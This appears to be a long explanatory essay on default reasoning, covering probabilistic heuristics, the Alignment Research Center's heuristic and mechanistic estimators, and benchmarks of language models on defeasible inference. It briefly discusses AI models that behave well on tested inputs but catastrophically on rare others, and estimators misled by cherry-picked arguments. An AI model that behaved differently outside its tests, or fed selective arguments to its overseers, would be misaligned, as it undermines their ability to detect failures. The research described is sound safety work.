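By the prime number theorem, a random whole number x from 1 to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The probability that x + 2 is prime is about the same. If we presume that the two events are independent, the probability that both numbers are prime is about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. Near 10,000 this gives one pair for every 85 numbers, or roughly one between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four (starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091), but we should expect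 some variation by chance.

The expected number of pairs grows without limit as N does. If we use the default again and treat different pairs as independent, we conclude that the probability of there being infinitely many twin primes is 1.

If we replace x + 2 with x + 1, every step still works, and we conclude with probability 1 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues explain that the probability of 1 allows for bad luck in how the primes fall, but not for a relation we have overlooked.

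There are relations between x and x + 2 as well, though they do less damage. If x is a prime greater than 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. If the numbers were independent, the probability that 3 divides neither of them would be 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. It is really 1/3, because x has to leave a remainder of 2, so we multiply the estimate by 3/4. For 5 the factor is 15/16, and for larger primes it gets closer and closer to 1. Together the factors give

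2 × 3/4 × 15/16 × … ≈ 1.32,

so the revised estimate is about 32 per cent higher than N/(ln N)². This agrees with the counts so far, but without a proof we can't rule out another relation that would change it completely.

Such a relation can be hard to see. The same default gives a probability of 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers, but it has none. The default fails because one solution would generate infinitely many others. Careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

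Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously. It measures how often the default yields an answer, but because the problems are unsolved, it can't show how often the answer is right.

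### A circuit with three inputs

Logic circuits are a simpler place to study the default. A circuit takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and passes them through gates, and we want to know how often it outputs 1 if every input is a fair coin flip. The example in the 2022 paper has three inputs, and its last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two AND gates does. We can build such a circuit from inputs a, b and c as follows:

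P = "a or b", Q = "b or c", S = "exactly one of a and c",

output = "exactly one of (P and S) and (Q and S)".

Suppose we treat the inputs of every gate as independent. Then P and Q are each 1 with probability 3/4, S is 1 with probability 1/2, and each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8. The probability that the final output is 1 is then 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47 per cent. But if we try all eight combinations of inputs, the output is 1 only when a alone is 1 or c alone is 1, so the true probability is 2/8, or 25 per cent.

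The mistake is at the last gate, because the two AND gates share the input S and so tend to agree. Both are 1 for 2/8 of the input combinations, whereas assuming independence gives 9/64. If someone points this out, we can correct the estimate to 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 2/8 = 2/8, which is the exact value.

### Estimators and verifiers

Christiano and colleagues want a program that makes such corrections by itself when someone supplies the argument. They compare it to a proof verifier, which takes a statement and a supposed proof and answers "proved", "refuted" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator takes a quantity and any number of arguments, and always returns a best guess, even when it has no arguments. It has to consider all the arguments together, because Alice may have a reason to raise the estimate and Bob a reason to lower it. A verifier can take proofs one at a time, since a single proof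 settles the question. (A logical inductor isn't a substitute, because it would learn to trust such arguments only after seeing them make good predictions.)

Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

- *Constant expectations.* The estimate of a fixed number c is c.
- *Linearity.* The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- *Respect for proofs.* Anyone who can prove that X is at least 0 can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator has.
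- *Independence of irrelevant arguments.* An argument that has nothing to do with X doesn't change the estimate of X.
- *Invariance to repetition and rearrangement.* Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- *Presumption of independence.* If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

They leave "irrelevant" and "no reason" undefined, and they knew of no estimator with all six properties.

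An estimator can easily fail to be linear. One example returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity. Suppose that A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove more than that. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) is 1, so their sum is 1. But the estimator gives each of them 1/2, and these estimates add up to 2.

A better candidate, cumulant propagation, works through a calculation step by step. It tracks averages and whichever relations are included in the arguments, and assumes all other relations are zero. But it doesn't respect proofs. Suppose that A has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that B is always −A. Then (A + B)² is always 0. In its expansion, A² and B² average 1 each and 2AB averages −2. If the arguments include only the relation between A and B, the estimator counts the −2 but leaves out the two variances. It then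 estimates (A + B)² as −2, although squares are provably never negative. We could replace negative estimates of squares with 0, but a simple version of this repair breaks linearity.

A good argument should also keep its effect when other arguments are added. Christiano and colleagues want a formal version of the twin-prime argument that keeps the estimate close to the accepted figure whatever anyone adds. Anyone who could still change the estimate substantially would have either made a major discovery in number theory or got the estimator to accept a spurious argument. But nobody has defined "spurious", so for now mathematicians have to rely on their own sense of what would be surprising.

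### A valid proof in the wrong direction

Christiano and colleagues deliberately left one attractive property off their list. Monotonic improvement would mean that an extra argument never increases the error:

|new estimate − X| ≤ |old estimate − X|.

Suppose that A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we know nothing else about them. We estimate A + B + C as 0. Then someone proves that A = 1, so we raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and our error has grown from 1 to 2. The proof is still valid, and raising the estimate was the right response to it, because the new estimate is closer than the old one for the other three combinations of B and C.

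More argument can also worsen estimates in number theory. Christiano and colleagues first put the chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers at 2.8 per cent. Checking the case a = 6 lowers this to 2.3 per cent, and accounting for multiples of a solution also being solutions lowers it to 1.4 per cent. Accounting for the uneven spread of fourth powers then raises it to 1.7 per cent, and accounting for their remainders after division by 5 raises it to 2.2 per cent. Fermat proved that there is no solution, so the last two corrections, although sound, made the estimate worse. Similarly, if the right factor for the twin-prime estimate is 1.32, correcting only for odd numbers moves the factor from 1 to 2, which is further away.

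Giving up a conclusion is different from becoming less accurate. When we notice that one of x and x + 1 must be even, we give up the belief that there are infinitely many such pairs, which makes us more accurate. When we learn that A = 1, we don't have to give up any claim about A, B or C, but our estimate of their sum may get worse. So a proof that a conclusion persists doesn't show that estimates improve, and an estimator whose estimates usually improve may still have to abandon a conclusion. Further deduction from true premises never forces us to give up a conclusion or makes us less accurate.

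### Choosing which proofs to show

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) estimates the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before we calculate them, we treat each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so we estimate the sum as 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. The sum is 78, so this first proof makes the estimate slightly worse, but proving all 20 digits makes it exact.

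Suppose someone wants the estimate to be high, and proves only the digits that are 5 or more. These nine digits add up to 60. The estimator still uses 4.5 for each of the other 11, so its estimate is 60 + 49.5 = 109.5. Someone who wants a low estimate can prove those 11 digits instead. They add up to 18, which gives 18 + 40.5 = 58.5. All the proofs are valid, but both estimates are further from the true total of 78 than the 90 we had with no proofs.

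If both people present their proofs, the estimator gets the right answer. But if there were 10³⁰ digits to add up, either person could keep presenting proofs for longer than anyone could listen. Christiano and colleagues concluded in 2022 that someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find them. They discuss increasingly severe versions of the problem. In some, cherry-picked arguments keep an estimator from reaching a reasonable estimate in any finite time. A human listener might become suspicious if nobody ever mentioned a low digit, but a heuristic estimator receives only the arguments, with no record of how anyone chose them.

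### Predictable errors

We can still ask an estimator not to make errors that it could have predicted. If it expects the next argument to raise its estimate, it should raise the estimate now. The 2024 paper expresses this idea in two conditions. Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. For any smaller set Π′ taken from Π, *iterated estimation* requires that

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

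Before the estimator sees the proof about √101, for example, its best guess about its next estimate should be 90. *Error orthogonality* requires that the estimator also can't predict its error about Y from its estimate of any other quantity X. For any sets Π₁ and Π₂ taken from Π,

G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0.

If the estimate of Y tended to be too low whenever the estimate of X was high, we could improve the estimate of Y by adding a small multiple of the estimate of X.

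Both conditions concern the estimator's estimates of its own output. A programmer could therefore satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule for questions about the estimator itself, without making it any better at arithmetic. So Christiano and colleagues also consider conditions on how the estimator performs on a known distribution of problems. The simplest is that its errors average zero.

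If A, B and C are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, an estimator that always gives 0 for their sum Y passes this test. A stricter test chooses a predictor X and requires the average of (Y − estimate) × X to be zero. If X is A, the estimator that always gives 0 fails, because (A + B + C) × A averages 1. An estimator that gives the value of A passes, because (B + C) × A averages 0. We can prove such a result about accuracy, but the proof holds only for the distribution we chose.

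An estimator that passes may also be too hard to compute. One of the paper's test problems is to estimate the average product of several jointly normal variables, which follow bell curves and may be correlated. For four variables that each average zero, the exact answer is a sum of three terms, one for each way of pairing the variables. With 20 variables, the sum has 654,729,075 terms. Christiano and colleagues prove that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a propositional formula. They conjecture that no accurate estimator is practical to compute, although they can compute approximately accurate ones under some assumptions about the predictors.

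Their other test problem is the permanent of a matrix. To calculate it, we consider every way of choosing one entry from each row and each column, multiply the entries in each choice, and add up the products. For three predictors, they get an accurate estimator by linear regression, which fits a formula so that the remaining errors are uncorrelated with the predictors. They still count permanents as a case where they met a barrier to accurate estimation.

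### Competing with random sampling

Both papers came mainly from researchers at the Alignment Research Center, an organisation that looks for ways to stop AI systems from acting against human intentions. In 2025 the center adopted a goal that is easier to test. Its *Competing with sampling* drops the requirement that an argument be valid and instead requires the resulting estimate to be at least as good as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation.

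Anyone who can run a neural network can estimate its average output by trying N random inputs. The mean squared error of this estimate is the variance of the output divided by N, so there is always a standard to meet. According to the *matching sampling principle*, every type of network has an estimator that can meet it. For any setting of the network's parameters, there should be an explanation, not much longer than the parameters themselves, with which the estimator

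- takes no longer than about N runs of the network,
- has a mean squared error no larger than sampling would have, and
- is "mechanistic", meaning that it works from the network's structure.

The explanation could make the estimate accurate just by stating the average output. To prevent this, the principle tests the estimator on a random question from a large set about the same network and averages the errors over the questions.

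The centre has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but an example shows what it means. Suppose the arguments so far give a default estimate of 0 for a network's average output. The estimator then tries 100 of the 1,024 possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator uses the 100 known outputs and keeps its default of 0 for the others, so its estimate is 100/1,024, or about 0.1. If the network always outputs 1, this estimate is far too low, and the estimator can improve it only by checking more inputs or getting an explanation of why the output is always 1.

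The principle depends on the belief that surprising behaviour always has a short enough explanation. For some behaviour, the explanation may only identify what to check. If a circuit has 100 inputs but uses only ten of them, it can output 1 for 49 per cent of the combinations by chance. An explanation can identify those ten, and the estimator can then check all 1,024 combinations of them, whereas sampling needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49 per cent from 50. If the estimator has time for only 512 runs, it will do only slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle is only that the estimator can match sampling.

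The researchers accept this handicap because an AI model might behave well on every input they try and badly on others. They want to estimate how often a model's output would be catastrophic, and then train the model to lower that estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and the researchers can tell from the model's structure that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about 3 million. The researchers must establish independence first, because if the three conditions always occur together, a catastrophe is a trillion times more likely than they estimated, and they have repeated the mistake about x and x + 1.

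A proof would remove that risk, but Christiano and colleagues expect proofs to be impossible for many questions about modern machine learning, because a proof has to rule out every relation that might matter. Their example is a function f that gives 0 or 1 for each whole number without any pattern, and the claim that, for every N above 100, more than 1 per cent of its first N values are 1s. If we treat the values as coin flips, the chance that the claim is false is less than one in 10²⁸. But a proof would need some pattern in f, so the claim may be true but unprovable.

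### Wide random networks

The clearest success so far is with untrained neural networks. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest kinds, each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the total, often one that replaces negative totals with 0. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses cumulant propagation to estimate the average output of MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs, without running the networks.

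Suppose a unit's total averages 0. If we tracked only averages, we would estimate the unit's average output as 0 too. If we also know that the total has a variance of 1, and we presume it is normally distributed, we get an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, because the function turns negative totals into 0. The method also tracks relations between pairs of units and among three or more, up to some maximum order K. It presumes that all higher-order relations are zero.

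Wu and colleagues prove that their best method reaches a mean squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the number of units in each layer. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². With 256 units in each layer and a target error of 1/n², their method needs about 17 million operations and sampling needs about 4.3 billion, ignoring constant factors. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial functions in the units, and a target error no larger than about 1/n².

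This is a proof of accuracy for a default reasoner, and its premise is easy to satisfy because the researchers chose the weights at random themselves. But it covers only the average over all random choices of weights, so it doesn't guarantee a good estimate for any particular network.

In tests with 256 units per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and by a factor of 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow networks, raising K sometimes made the estimates less accurate, so tracking more relations doesn't guarantee improvement here either. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code, according to the Alignment Research Center's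 *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. In one test, it used about as much arithmetic as taking 5,695 samples. An event with a probability of two in a million would almost certainly not appear in that many samples, but for events about that rare, the method's typical error was less than 30 per cent of the true probability. Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

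### Trained networks

Training changes the weights for a purpose, so they are no longer random, and high-order relations can become important. A method that presumes these relations are zero will miss them. The researchers hope to supply the missing relations in an explanation that they would update at each training step.

They have tried this on a small case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. *Competing with sampling* reports substantial progress but no full solution. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the explanation has room to describe the function the network computes. The estimator must then sum an infinite series based on that description. It can approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, but the researchers were still looking for an efficient method for less extreme widths.

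For larger trained networks, the principle is a bold conjecture. Wu and colleagues give the example that, if mechanistic estimates can match any other method, we should be able to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of their strategies.

The claim that an explanation always exists is also hard to refute, because researchers who fail to find one may not have looked in the right place. The Alignment Research Center has a more useful and more easily tested version of the claim, in which a program monitors training and builds the explanation along the way, taking no more than about as long as the training itself. If this worked, it would roughly double the cost of training.

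Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center argues in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that watching a network's training is necessary. He points out that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its behaviour. If a trained network's weights were scrambled like that, studying the finished network would be hopeless.

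Winer also says the researchers lack a good way to write explanations down and a complete account of how an estimator should use them. They have spent little time on real data that no formula describes, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. He admits they don't fully understand even one non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into a better estimate, and says continued failure to find good examples in simple models would be "a huge red flag".

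In 2026 the centre and the competition platform AIcrowd announced a public contest to improve the estimators, with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal but "remarkably hard", so the contest starts with random networks. AIcrowd also notes that existing methods break down as networks get deeper.

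## Large language models: default reasoning tested rather than proved

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Nobody can yet work out from its weights how it will behave, so researchers test how it handles defaults by asking it questions. It can usually answer correctly when asked whether Tweety flies, although no programmer gave it a rule about birds. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) describes the rules in such systems as "learned dispositions" to produce certain outputs for certain inputs.

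We could prove that the access program followed its rule because the rule was written down. A language model also has an exact program, which multiplies and adds billions of numbers. But proving that a computer did this arithmetic correctly wouldn't show whether the model stops answering "Tweety flies" after we add that Tweety is a penguin, because no default is written in the arithmetic. We could write down a default ourselves and check whether the model always follows it, but there are 10⁶⁰ ways to string together 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, so we can only try some inputs and mark the answers.

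### Dogs, hummingbirds and zarpies

Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 20 patterns of default inference. A typical question is whether we can defeasibly infer that David has a tail from the premises "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog". Each pattern had 20 such questions. Another 20 used invented words, such as "zarpies", so that a model couldn't rely on what it had read about dogs. In the basic test, called zero-shot because the prompt contains no worked examples, the model could answer only "yes" or "no".

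On the 15 patterns the researchers considered uncontroversial, Claude 3 Opus gave the expected answer 96.5 per cent of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0 per cent and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 93.5 per cent. Four more models scored above 90 per cent, eleven between 78 and 89, seven close to 50, and three far lower.

The researchers compare these scores with the 50 per cent that a model would get by guessing. But the expected answer is "yes" for 12 of the 15 patterns, so if every pattern counts equally, a program that always answered "yes" would score 80 per cent. Claude 3 Opus did much better than that, while Llama 2 Chat 70B scored slightly lower, at 78 per cent.

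A second test checked for this kind of agreeableness. For the simplest pattern, the one about David's tail, the 28 models accepted the default inference 80 per cent of the time on average. When asked whether the conclusion follows *deductively*, they said yes about 75 per cent of the time, although the correct answer is no because "Dogs have a tail" allows exceptions. They said yes about as often when the premise became "All dogs have a tail", which makes "yes" correct. The models that did best on the default question also tended to do worst on the deductive one.

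Kirkpatrick and Sterken conclude that most models either fail to separate default from deductive inference or read "dogs" as "all dogs". They add that some may tend to say yes. That tendency can't fully explain the results, because the models correctly refused the default conclusion 87 per cent of the time when the premises explicitly stated that a particular animal was an exception. But if a model does read "birds fly" as "all birds fly", a penguin that can't fly contradicts the rule instead of being an exception to it.

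Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, made many of the models less accurate. Among the 18 models that had scored above 75 per cent without it, accuracy fell by an average of 11.14 percentage points. Four of the 18 improved, one version of GPT-4o by 17 points, while two Llama 2 models lost more than 40 points each. Without those two and Yi Chat 34B, which together account for over half of the total fall, the average fall is 5.6 points.

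Some of the written explanations show what went wrong. In one question, hummingbirds drink nectar, Henry and Frank are hummingbirds, and Frank doesn't drink nectar. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote that Henry probably drinks nectar, but it answered "no" because the inference could turn out false, which is true of any default inference.

### Giving up a conclusion

These questions present all the premises at once, so they don't show whether a model withdraws a conclusion it has already drawn. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) reveal the facts one at a time. Their program generates chains of defaults about made-up things, adds a fact, and asks whether the conclusion now holds. The model can answer "yes", "no" or "unknown", and the program computes the right answer at every step. They ran 900 of these conversations with each of nine models.

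GPT-5.1 almost never retracted a conclusion. In the conversations about default rules, after it had accepted a conclusion, it answered correctly about 97 per cent of the time when the next fact supported that conclusion and 3.5 per cent of the time when the next fact defeated it. This failure is hard to see from its overall score, because it still answered 64 per cent of the easy questions about default conclusions and 55 per cent of the hard ones correctly. Llama 3.1 8B often made the opposite mistake. In conversations about categories and subcategories, it changed its answer after 36 per cent of the facts that should have made no difference.

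Results for GPT-5-mini suggest that we can't get around the lack of stated rules by asking the model for them. After each new fact, Sadhu and colleagues also asked the model whether the fact had strengthened or weakened the case for the conclusion. When a fact defeated a conclusion that GPT-5-mini had accepted, the model correctly said "weakened" 95 per cent of the time, but it gave the right answer about the conclusion itself only 20 per cent of the time.

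Reasoning before answering sometimes helped a great deal. With its "thinking" mode off, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points less accurate on defeating facts than on supporting ones. With the mode on, the difference was less than one point. But GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before it answers, had a gap of 67 points.

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, built on a formal system called ASPIC+, in which more reasoning also generally helped. As in Pollock's OSCAR, arguments consist of strict and default steps, and some arguments defeat others. The 12 tasks range from working out which claims survive to adding rules that overturn a given conclusion. A program generates the problems and computes or checks the answers. A second, independently written program agreed with it about which claims survive in all 11,400 cases the researchers compared.

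The researchers tested 18 models on 1,440 problems. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4 per cent at high reasoning effort and 61.5 per cent at low effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview followed with 62.9 per cent, then DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 45.0 per cent. The researchers did not test Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's proprietary ones. Many failures were near misses. On problems that asked for the status of several claims, DeepSeek's model earned 89.7 per cent with partial credit but got every claim right in only 34.2 per cent.

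These results don't show that the earlier finding about chain-of-thought prompting was wrong. Developers now train many models to reason at length, which may have fixed the problem. But the tasks also differ, because extra steps help in tracing a long chain of arguments, whereas the question about Henry has only one step and depends on what "defeasibly infer" means. None of these studies compared the same model with and without reasoning on both kinds of question.

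### Answers that a solver can check

A researcher can ask a model for a rule, rather than a "yes" or "no", and have a program check it. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) gives models a default that has gone wrong and asks them to say who the exceptions are. The puzzles use letters for properties and relations, but a concrete version might start from "people who work for a bank have a pension, unless they are abnormal". In one small world, Ann works for a bank and has no pension. In another, the same is true of Bob. If an agency pays both of them, the rule "anyone paid by an agency is abnormal" repairs the default in both worlds. The model has to write a single rule in first-order logic that works in all the worlds it is given, usually between six and ten, while making as few people abnormal as it can. A solver called Z3 then checks the rule exactly.

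Batzoglou gave 600 of these puzzles to eleven models in early 2026. He also checked each rule on five fresh worlds that the model hadn't seen. The results for five of the models were:

| Model | Rule works in the worlds shown | Rule works in the fresh worlds | Average size of a working rule, in symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 69.7% | 12 |
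| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9% | 80.6% | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 66 |

The fresh worlds came from the same generator as the originals and were, if anything, easier, since Batzoglou had chosen some of the originals specifically so that simple wrong rules would fail on them. GPT-5.4 made fewer unnecessary exceptions than any other model, but its rules were long and picked out particular cases. Such rules fit the exceptions they already cover but may miss new ones.

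When Z3 accepts a rule, that is permanent proof that the rule repairs the given default in the worlds shown. In one version of the puzzle, some facts are unknown, and the rule has to work however they turn out. With 20 unknown facts in a world, a single check covers over a million possibilities. The proof still holds as those facts become known, but it doesn't cover new worlds. In this version, 99 per cent of Opus 4.6's rules passed on the worlds shown and 49 per cent on fresh ones. The proof also doesn't cover the next rule the model writes, even for the same worlds.

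If a rule treats everyone who works for a bank as abnormal, it holds in every possible world, because the default never applies and so has no counterexamples. We can prove this in one line, but we can no longer use the rule to draw any conclusions about pensions. Batzoglou therefore checks whether a rule works and also counts its unnecessary exceptions.

A checker can also accept an exception that is too narrow. In *DeFAb*, Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026) remove pieces from small theories based on the Gene Ontology, a database of what genes do, and ask models to repair them. In some tasks, the model has to withdraw one wrong prediction without losing any others. If the rule is that birds fly and one penguin doesn't, exempting only that penguin passes the test, although the theory still predicts that the next penguin will fly. Two of the six models solved all 336 tasks, but so did a simple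 symbolic search. Cooper and colleagues are now designing tasks that specify which other cases an exception should cover.

Developers can use such a checker to train a model as well as to test it. Deveci and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, whenever the checker accepted its answer, and its success on new problems rose from 20.4 to 53.3 per cent. Most of the gain came from tasks that involve changing a set of rules or preferences, where success rose from 24 to 80 per cent. On another benchmark, where the model should give up an earlier conclusion in light of new evidence, it almost never did so before training, and training made no difference.

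The model can also write the defaults down and leave the reasoning to another program. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026), language models translate ordinary text into logic programs like the one for the building, and a solver works out what follows. Results improved most when the model repeatedly corrected its own program. Because the rules are written down again, we can prove that the conclusions conform to them, but the translation may be wrong. If the model turns "staff may enter unless suspended" into a rule that leaves out the suspension, the solver will let Ben in even though it follows the program correctly.

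### Who decides whether Fido is hairy?

Every score so far depends on an answer key. Kirkpatrick and Sterken took theirs from experts' judgements in the literature on default reasoning. In one of their uncontroversial patterns, dogs are hairy, dogs have four legs, and Fido is a three-legged dog. The expected answer is that we may infer that Fido is hairy. But they cite experiments by Renée Elio and Francis Jeffry Pelletier in which people often resisted default conclusions about an individual that had already broken another default. Rational closure doesn't support the inference about Fido either, for the same reason that it doesn't let us infer that penguins have wings. A model that answers "no" is therefore marked wrong even though many ordinary people and rational closure would agree with it.

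The prompt may favour one logic over another. In one version of the test, the researchers first gave the models a few solved examples, one of which says we can infer that Nixon is politically active. Reiter's sceptical reasoner accepts this conclusion, but defeasible logic can't prove it.

Computing the answer key doesn't settle such disagreements. Sadhu and colleagues computed theirs with a procedure based on a theory of inheritance that Horty helped to develop, and they didn't compare its answers with people's. Deveci and colleagues use more than one way of comparing arguments, which makes the choice of method visible. Suppose Ben is on an unreliable staff list and has no badge. A strong default allows staff to enter, and a default of medium strength bars people without a badge. Under the "last-link" principle, we compare the final step in each argument. The staff rule is stronger than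 the badge rule, so Ben may enter. Under the "weakest-link" principle, we compare the weakest step in each argument. The list is weaker than the badge rule, so he may not enter. The checker can work out the right answer under either principle, but the company has to choose the principle.

### Three hundred correct answers

Suppose we have settled on an answer key, and a model answers every test question correctly. Let p be the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen question. The probability that it gets through n independent questions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that we can't rule out with 95 per cent confidence, we set this equal to 5 per cent:

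(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 correct answers, the limit is about 1 per cent. A model with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would have a 4.9 per cent chance of answering all 300 questions correctly.

For the two models that solved all 336 of the *DeFAb* tasks, the formula gives a limit of 0.9 per cent. But only 36 of those tasks involved withdrawing a prediction, and for them alone the limit is about 8 per cent. Those 36 come from 29 families of related tasks. If a model that can solve one task in a family can solve them all, there are only 29 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 10 per cent. By the same formula, a rule in Batzoglou's puzzles that works in all five fresh worlds could still fail in up to 45 per cent of the worlds the generator produces.

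Testing also takes many trials to rule out rare failures. To get the limit on the failure rate down to one in a million, we would need about three million correct answers in a row. This is one reason the Alignment Research Center wants estimates based on a network's structure instead.

The limit applies only while new questions come from the same source as the test questions. Suppose that one test question in 1,000 contains a defeater, and that the model fails on exactly those questions. It has a 74 per cent chance of answering 300 test questions without a mistake. If it does, we would conclude, correctly, that it fails on at most 1 per cent of questions from that source. But if a hospital then uses the model for cases in which half the questions contain a defeater, it will fail half the time. In Pollock's terms, learning that the questions have changed is an undercutting defeater for our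 trust in the model.

Small changes to the order of a prompt can change a model's score. When Kirkpatrick and Sterken swapped the two premises in questions such as "sparrows are birds, and birds fly, so do sparrows fly?", Code Llama 13B's score rose from zero to about 80 per cent. A proof doesn't depend on the order of its premises. Sadhu and colleagues asked two questions after each new fact. When they swapped the order of those questions, one of the Gemma 4 models, which had handled supporting and defeating facts equally well, was 26 percentage points worse on the defeating ones. A new version of a model needs new tests too, because p may have changed even if the questions haven't.

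We can guard against one kind of change by testing different kinds of question separately. If the model answers 300 questions with defeaters and 300 without, all correctly, the upper limit on its error rate is about 1 per cent for each kind and for any mixture of the two, though our confidence that both limits hold may be as low as 90 per cent. This would cover the hospital's cases if they differed from the test only in how often defeaters occur. It wouldn't cover a kind of defeater that the test left out.
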